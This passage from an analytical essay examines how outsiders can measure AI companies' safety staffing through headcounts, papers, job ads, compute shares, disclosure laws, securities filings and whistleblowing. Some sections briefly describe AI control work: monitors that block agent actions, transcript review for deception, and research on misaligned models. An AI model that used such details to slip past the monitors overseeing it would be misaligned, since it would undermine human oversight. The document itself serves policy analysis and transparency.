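The outsider sees the same 150 people in every row. A headline saying the company cut its safety staff by a quarter is wrong if the company is telling the truth, but about right if all 50 people have stopped working on safety. Someone who counts only alignment researchers will report that the company has none left, whichever row is true.

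Scattering a team across departments hides departures as well as the share of time staff spend on the team's work. If ten people leave a team of 50 in a year and nobody replaces them, the team visibly shrinks to 40, but if the same ten people leave ten different departments, their departures look like ordinary turnover. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the former evaluators still share a manager, whether that manager can insist on a test, or whether the most experienced of them now work on something else. The argument over OpenAI's Preparedness team was hard to settle for much the same reason.

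Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who checked the original 50 names on LinkedIn might find 45 still at the company and conclude that little had changed. But some of the 45 could have left safety work altogether without their profiles showing it.

A company could answer most of these questions by reporting three numbers before and after a reorganisation: how many people work in each function, what share of their time they spend on it, and how many of them report to someone responsible for a product launch. The personnel department may not know how people split their time, since those who do so rarely keep records of it. Managers would have to estimate the split, knowing that outsiders might judge them on their estimates.

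### Counting papers and posts

Some researchers avoid the problem of job titles by counting what companies publish. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, for example, examined 59 posts on OpenAI's blog dating back to 2016, 86 on Anthropic's dating back to 2021, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publication index, which began only in 2023.

Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share of safety work had changed. The share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. It fell clearly at Anthropic, which surprised him. He concluded that people might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally based on their current output.

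A paper's title gives little information about its subject, and rounding the model's estimates discards some of that information. If ten papers each have a 40% chance of being about safety, the best estimate is that four of them are, but rounding each one down gives a count of zero. The count could miss much of the safety work at a company whose papers often combine safety and capabilities.

A more serious problem is that the count depends on what the companies choose to publish and where. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't included. Finke said he would have to make a second version. He had already suggested that Anthropic's safety share might have fallen because people working on products such as its coding tool had begun to post more. If a company publishes 10 safety posts a year and its other posts go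 from 10 to 30, the safety share drops from 50% to 25% without any change in safety research.

Another reader objected that DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models. Companies publish such work freely, so DeepMind's many science papers make safety look like a smaller share of its research than at OpenAI or Anthropic. The reader thought the important question was what fraction of work on the leading language models concerned safety, and that outsiders could not answer it from public data. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after perhaps six months, but the reader said they rarely share research that improves their best models.

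That objection seems right, and it rules out any comparison of safety with capabilities based on publications. If a company publishes most of its safety research and hides most of its capabilities research, safety will seem to be a very large share of its work, however few safety staff it has. Finke acknowledged this kind of problem, describing the analysis as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to what he wanted to know. He suggested weighting papers by their number of authors to better reflect the effort behind them.

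Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, had a more modest aim. They wanted to know which kinds of safety research the companies were doing, so that governments and charities could support the kinds that companies neglected. They looked for papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and found 80:

| Area | Papers |
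|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

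A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation. To find papers that weren't on company websites, the researchers searched a preprint server for titles containing certain safety terms. They then read titles and abstracts, and sometimes whole papers, and put each paper in the single category that fitted best. They changed some of the categories after having a language model check them.

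These rules make sense for finding gaps in research but would work poorly for counting staff. A paper with one author counts as much as a paper with thirty. If a university student is first author and five company researchers did much of the work, the rules exclude the paper unless the company also put it on its website. An interpretability paper that also improves evaluations counts only once. The first version of the study also missed relevant papers because of problems in the code, and Delaney and her co-authors had to issue a correction.

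Secrecy also affects some subjects more than others. Delaney and colleagues note that companies can publish interpretability research fairly safely, whereas some robustness research could help attackers get around a model's defences. They also cite commercial secrets, national security and the time it takes to write papers as reasons not to publish. The table may therefore overstate interpretability's share of the work and understate that of robustness. An evaluator who spends a year testing whether a model can help make a pathogen may produce only a long internal report, which a search would not find.

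The study left out governance research, the protection of models against theft, and fixes to systems already in use, so it would miss most of a safeguards group's work. It could also overcount safety work by including 31 papers on human feedback, because Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. An outsider who counts all 31 as safety research will credit the company with more safety work than one who thinks most of them would have been written anyway.

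An old map of publications also can't show what staff work on now. It includes no papers on controlling models that may be misaligned, but by 2026 monitoring such models had become a major job at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the people doing that job may well have been writing about human feedback in 2022.

### Job advertisements

Job postings are among the few staffing data that outsiders can collect without guessing, because companies must publish them to attract applicants. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The share for sales and related jobs had risen in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

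The percentages describe the jobs the companies wanted to fill, which Denain and Hutcheson warn can differ greatly from the companies' actual staff. So they don't establish that safety research is shrinking. A team with 20 vacancies may be large and growing, or it may not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or to none. A settled team may have no vacancies, so an outsider relying on advertisements would miss it.

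Small percentages can also represent many people, and the 7% figure for research listings doesn't show how many safety researchers OpenAI hired. OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips, or 3% of its listed roles, so it must have had roughly 700 listings in all. Research would then account for about 50. If one in five of those concerned safety and each led to two hires, OpenAI would gain 20 safety researchers, more than the entire technical staff listed for it in the 2025 survey.

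Counts of job vacancies leave out work that a company buys from outside or gets from another part of its parent company. xAI advertised 27 jobs for people who produce or label training data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated openings for this work. Denain and Hutcheson explain that other developers also need large-scale human labelling but tend to outsource it. Similarly, a company that pays an outside firm to attack its models may advertise fewer safety-testing jobs than one that employs its own testers, yet do just as much testing.

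Advertisements are much better at showing what kind of work a company wants done. In July 2026, Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models, and the advertisements described the harms, skills and duties involved. They are good evidence that Anthropic was expanding this function. To find out how far the expansion had got, a researcher would need to check some months later which advertisements had gone and whether new people had announced that they had taken the jobs.

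### Why headcount says less as AI does more of the research

All of these methods assume that headcount is a reasonable measure of work. That assumption has become weaker because AI agents now do a substantial part of the research. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026).

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its model development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from a month of internal work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how people did each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work, which roughly means that it did most of a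 task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the work with full autonomy, but was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

These figures deserve some caution because Claude was grading its own contribution. They also cover research and development in general, and the share in alignment research could be higher or lower. Still, generous grading alone can't explain a rise from under 1% to about a quarter in six months. In August, a safety researcher could delegate whole tasks that they would have done themselves in February.

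A simple model of research shows what this does to a headcount. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour includes work by people and AI. The two exponents add to 1, so doubling labour and computing power together doubles progress. Doubling labour alone increases progress by only about 46%, because the researchers then have more ideas than they can test.

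Suppose Greenblatt's formula, which is about progress in AI software, also holds for safety research. A team shrinks from 100 people to 50, and AI makes each remaining person four times as productive. The team's labour has doubled, and with the same computing power it makes 46% more progress than before. If it also loses half its computing power, it makes about 7% more. In both cases, an outsider who relied on LinkedIn would report that the company had cut its safety research in half.

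The example is only partly reassuring, because AI also speeds up the people making models more capable. If both groups become four times as productive, safety researchers will be no better able to keep up than before. They could even fall behind, because AI may be better at tasks with a clear score, such as making a program run faster, than at deciding whether a model is hiding something.

Adjusting a headcount for AI's help would require an estimate of how much AI adds, and analysts disagree about the amount. METR estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli thinks the share is less than half, because a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. Converting people to "effective researchers" would therefore be little better than another intuitive guess.

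Computing power is an alternative to counting people, and Anthropic has published some figures. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12%.

The 6% is a share of computing power, so it can't be compared with Olson's 3.4%, which is a share of people at four companies. The 6% also understates some kinds of work. IT之家 reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research often needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so the share does not directly represent the company's overall effort. Somebody reading transcripts for signs of deception may use hardly any. The figure also covers a single week, which may not be typical, especially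 if a large training run starts or finishes in it.

Classifying computing power raises the problem of definition again. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run, including details such as who ran it and which model it used, then sort the jobs and publish the totals. In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities research uses 66% of its computing power. They devote a supplement to where capabilities research ends and other research begins, the same question Delaney and colleagues faced with human feedback.

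Companies that wanted to look careful could also label jobs dishonestly. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would be unreliable if companies did much of this, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to tell whether a company had cut capabilities research from 66% to 20%. If they mean percentage points, though, the error would be as large as the share that Anthropic reported for safety, and outsiders could not tell from the totals whether safety work had doubled or disappeared.

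Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how well people and automated systems oversee AI agents, which may be its most useful measure for judging the staff. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and a real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions. A second system checked finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most serious went to human reviewers.

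If each of those 50 transcripts takes an hour to read, reviewing them is a little more than one full-time job. Ten more reviewers would increase Anthropic's safety headcount only slightly, but they could read several hundred more transcripts a week. Improving the system that picks the 50 might catch more misbehaviour than hiring the ten reviewers, and it would not change the headcount.

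## What companies disclose and what stays private

Outsiders have to guess the size of safety teams because companies rarely have to disclose it. No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a frontier developer to publish how many people work on catastrophic risk or how much it spends on them. Developers must publish a good deal about their tests and procedures, and some must tell a regulator who is responsible for what.

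Outsiders could best judge a team's standing from its headcount, its budget, the person responsible for it and its reporting line. The table shows where they can find each of these. It includes New York's RAISE Act (a state law on frontier models) and the AI Safety Index (a twice-yearly ranking from the Future of Life Institute).

| Source | Headcount | Budget | Responsible person | Reporting line |
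|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | If the company chooses to name one | General description of governance |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Through the company's framework, if at all | General description of governance |
| EU code of practice | No figure required | No figure required | Yes, but mainly to the regulator | Partly, and mainly to the regulator |
| US securities filings | Whole company | Whole company | Executives and directors | Rarely |
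| AI Safety Index | If a company volunteers it | If a company volunteers it | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Companies' safety frameworks | No | No | Sometimes | Partly |
| Journalists and former staff | Estimates | Rarely | Often | Often, but soon out of date |
| Outside reviewers with inside access | They may see it but seldom publish it | They may see it but seldom publish it | Yes | Yes |

### Disclosure laws

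SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. On organisation, the framework must describe the company's approach to "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A paragraph about a committee could satisfy this without disclosing how many testers the committee relied on.

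When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It must send its assessments of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services instead, normally as a quarterly summary. It must also report critical safety incidents to the office, and the state's public-records law does not apply to those reports. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised summaries of the incidents.

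Companies may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer a vague promise of "appropriate" staffing to a specific number. If a framework promised 50 evaluators and the number fell to 45, the state could argue that the company had broken the law.

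Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The bill that legislators had passed in June required large developers to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Such a requirement gives the state someone to hold responsible, but the designated executive may have no staff. Like California's law, the amended act requires developers to publish a framework. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

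The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering staffing. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety chapter, signatories commit to "defining clear responsibilities" for managing large-scale risks at all levels of the organisation, and to "allocating appropriate resources" to the people responsible. The code lists these resources as people, money, access to information and computing power.

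Signatories give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model the code covers. The public gets summaries of these documents, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information from them. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, so it could ask a company how many evaluators it employs, but it would normally have to keep a confidential answer private.

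OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's full code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that signed may still tell the public little about staffing. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, does not name the team that tests its models.

### What securities filings reveal about staff

US securities law exists to protect investors, so a 2020 rule requires companies to describe their "human capital resources" only where the information is material to the business. This includes the number of people they employ and any measures their managers use to run the business. Companies don't have to break the total down by job. Microsoft divides its staff into a few broad groups, such as operations and product research. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives only one total, so readers can't tell from it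 how many people work at DeepMind or on its safety team.

A new accounting standard will make staffing slightly easier to track. Starting with their annual reports for 2027, listed companies must show how much of each main type of expense is employee pay. Investors will then be able to compare pay in research with pay in sales, but a company can still combine the pay of safety researchers with that of the people training its next model.

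Anthropic's prospectus offered a chance to learn more, because the company tells investors that safety is central to its purpose. Anthropic filed the first version on 26 October 2026 and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. The amendment brought the accounts up to the end of September, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). In mid-November the third amendment, *S-1/A-3*, put the offering at 825 million shares.

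The staffing and spending figures that reporters have taken from these filings cover the whole company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) puts the workforce at about 5,300 on 30 September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. In the first half of 2026, personnel costs were $3.152 billion, and computing and infrastructure costs were $8.945 billion. Nobody can work out a safety figure from these totals, though the full text could give one separately.

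Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July. Its safety budget can't be worked out by taking 6% of its computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of the year, which would give $537 million, because that bill also includes the cost of running Claude for customers.

Average pay is also a poor guide to what a safety team costs. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average cost of an Anthropic employee at $106,920 a month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. At that rate, 100 safety staff would cost $128 million a year. But the nuclear analyst job that Anthropic advertised in July offered a salary of at most $285,000. Shares and benefits would add to this, but a team of analysts probably costs far less per person than a team of senior researchers.

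By the same average, California's maximum fine for one violation is about what Anthropic spends on one employee in nine months.

Investors may also give companies a mild reason to keep safety teams small. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) lists revenue per employee among the good signs, at $6.6 million for Anthropic and $7.2 million for the chipmaker Nvidia. If Anthropic hired another 500 safety staff and its revenue stayed the same, its figure would fall to about $6 million. An investor who saw only the ratio might think the company had become less efficient.

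The filings disclose more about the dangers themselves. Rijo found a new warning in the first amendment that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Staff who assess that threshold would have known this already, but Anthropic made it public because it had to warn investors. Anthropic also disclosed, according to Fried, that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. On Kabir's revenue figure of $33.24 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Outsiders still don't know how many safeguards staff were working to stop these violations.

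Readers disagree about how frank the prospectus is. Fried thinks Anthropic wants every investor to know that its product poses existential risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both can be right, because a short warning can be striking to a financial reporter and still seem evasive to someone who has followed Anthropic for years. Lawyers write risk warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the number and tone of the warnings are not good evidence of how much safety work the company does.

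### The AI Safety Index and its survey

The Future of Life Institute collects public evidence for its AI Safety Index and sends each company a questionnaire. A panel of experts then grades the companies. The 2025 questionnaire covered whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams.

The latest edition appeared in July 2026. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies, and that Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas. The panel also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with "existential" threats.

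The rankings don't show which of the nine companies answered the survey. This is a serious gap for anyone using the index to study staffing, because a poor grade could mean either that a company has a weak safety team or that it has a decent one and didn't reply. Answering is voluntary, and a company with something embarrassing to report has more reason to stay silent. The answers are also self-reported, and an outsider can't easily check a claim that "a dedicated team" handles some risk.

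The index could still lead companies to disclose better information. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. If the institute published every company's answer on staffing, including refusals, and gave lower scores for refusing, a company competing for safety researchers might decide that it was losing recruits by not answering.

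### Why companies keep the rest private

Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed staffing table would show rivals which research a developer was prioritising. If its interpretability group had grown from 20 people to 80 in six months, a competitor might reasonably guess that the group had found something. California's law and the EU code both recognise trade secrets. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a staff total published several months late, since rivals already read one another's job advertisements and hire one another's staff.

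Security matters more for certain small teams. Suppose three people know how a company's filter for biological weapons works. Publishing their names would help anyone who wanted to bribe, threaten or deceive them. Even if the company published only the number, an attacker would learn how few people there were to find. A company can avoid most of this risk by combining small groups, so that the table shows 40 safeguards staff without revealing that three handle biology.

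Privacy can also limit what a company discloses about a small team. Colleagues who know the pay budget for a team of four can make a fair guess at what each member earns. Official statisticians often suppress or combine figures for very small groups for this reason, and a company could do the same.

None of these reasons explains why outsiders should have to guess who runs a team or which executive it reports to. Journalists work out much of this anyway. In May 2026 Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information updated a chart of Anthropic's organisation, which put the company at around 3,000 employees. The prospectus gave a figure of about 5,300 four and a half months later. Either Anthropic had grown by three-quarters or the chart was already out of date. A staff list for a single safety team would be harder to keep current.

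### Leaving agreements and whistleblowing

Contracts can keep former employees, the obvious people to ask, from talking. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox in May 2024, also forbade departing staff to disclose that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo expected that refusing to sign would cost him vested equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit documents and released former employees from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. OpenAI later published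 its whistleblowing policy, and by the summer of 2025 it was the only one of the seven companies in the AI Safety Index to have done so in full.

These changes let people express opinions about OpenAI but didn't end their ordinary duty to protect confidential information. A former researcher can now say that a safety team is too small, but could still breach their contract by using an internal staff list to prove it. This helps explain why the best-known figures on departures come from former employees' memories.

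In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, argued in an open letter that existing whistleblower protections were not enough, because they mostly cover reports of illegal conduct and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They wanted companies to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff go public if that failed. An employee who goes public might release a dangerous detail or be wrong. The signatories addressed part of this risk by accepting that staff should protect trade secrets wherever a proper channel for raising concerns existed.

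SB 53 adopted some of these ideas. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

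The new law's protection is narrow. Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at Anthropic, would probably not have qualified, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking. The new law doesn't protect disclosures to the press, and it may not help with understaffing. If a company cut a team of evaluators from ten to two, an employee would have to show that the cut created a specific danger or broke the company's framework, and a breach is harder to show if the framework is vague.

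Companies must notify these employees of their rights. A developer that notifies only the employees the law covers needs a list of them, and that list would be close to an official count of its safety staff. The state doesn't require companies to publish such a list, and a cautious company can avoid making one by notifying all its staff.

EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a channel for confidential reports. US rules prohibit companies from stopping people reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An Anthropic employee who believed that the prospectus misled investors about safety could report that to the SEC, whatever their contract said.

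### Reviewers with inside access

Outside reviewers can see things that a company would not publish. OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations assess its safety work from inside. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a promise to accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, while most of the company's other ideas for slowing AI development depend on the rest of the industry joining in.

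A reviewer who works on site can learn whether a team that exists on paper has enough people. She can ask who read last night's alerts, how long it took and who does the job when that person is on holiday. If one engineer is doing the work of a supposed team of six, the reviewer will probably notice within days. Reviews with this kind of access have found weaknesses that the companies' own staff had missed or had not yet fixed.

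The public learns only part of what reviewers see, because reviewers normally have to accept confidentiality terms and the company may check a report for sensitive details before it is published. Reviewers who want to be invited back also have some reason to soften their criticism. Companies could reduce these problems by agreeing in advance on a few facts that reviewers may always publish, such as whether the number of safety staff they met matched the company's figures.

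### A usable staffing report

A company could publish the most important facts on one page, twice a year. Here is how it might look for the invented company of 1,000 people:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Date and total workforce | 30 June, 1,000 employees |
| Alignment | 20 FTE |
| Evaluation and interpretability | 30 FTE |
| Safeguards | 60 FTE |
| Trust and safety | 90 FTE |
| Embedded safety work | 40 people, 20 FTE |
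| Contractors | 15 FTE, mostly testing safeguards |
| Changes since the last report | 12 people joined, 9 left the company, 5 moved to other work |
| Reporting lines | 150 FTE under the head of safety, 50 under the head of research, 20 under product managers |
| Responsible person | Head of safety, who can take a finding to the board |
| Resources | Safety's share of spending and of research computing over the six months |

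The entry for changes would have settled several arguments about OpenAI. When the company closed a team and promised that its work would continue, readers could have seen how many of the staff had left and how many had moved to other work. The report should also define each function and keep the definitions fixed. If a company changes a definition, it should give figures under both the old and new versions for a year.

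Companies would probably object first to the cost. If 100 managers each spent half a day, twice a year, estimating how their staff divided their time, the work would take 100 working days, or a little under $500,000 at Anthropic's average cost per employee. That is trivial for a company that spent $1.7 billion on its staff in a quarter, though a much smaller developer would need a simpler form.

A bigger problem is that a company under pressure could relabel product engineers as embedded safety staff and report a larger team without hiring anyone. An auditor could catch crude versions of this by picking 30 listed people at random and asking what they had worked on. If a fifth of the people on the list really did other jobs, the auditor would miss all of them about one time in 800. If only one in 20 did, the auditor would miss all of them about a fifth of the time. The auditor would have to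 be independent, and seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for involving internal auditors.

The report could also mislead people even if every number were accurate. AI agents now do part of the research, so a team could shrink while getting more done. A company that trained all its engineers to spot dangerous behaviour might report fewer specialists than one that left the job to a separate department. And if politicians or investors rewarded high headcounts, companies could hire junior reviewers cheaply instead of giving a few good alignment researchers the computing power they needed.

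These are good reasons not to set a minimum number of safety staff or rank companies by headcount, but weaker reasons for publishing nothing, because people already compare companies using guesses that differ by a factor of 13. The report would be most reliable for tracking a single company over time, since many of the quirks in its definitions would stay the same between editions. One company could start without waiting for a law. Stelling and colleagues point out that, for safety commitments in general, once one developer has done something, its rivals find it harder to call it impractical.
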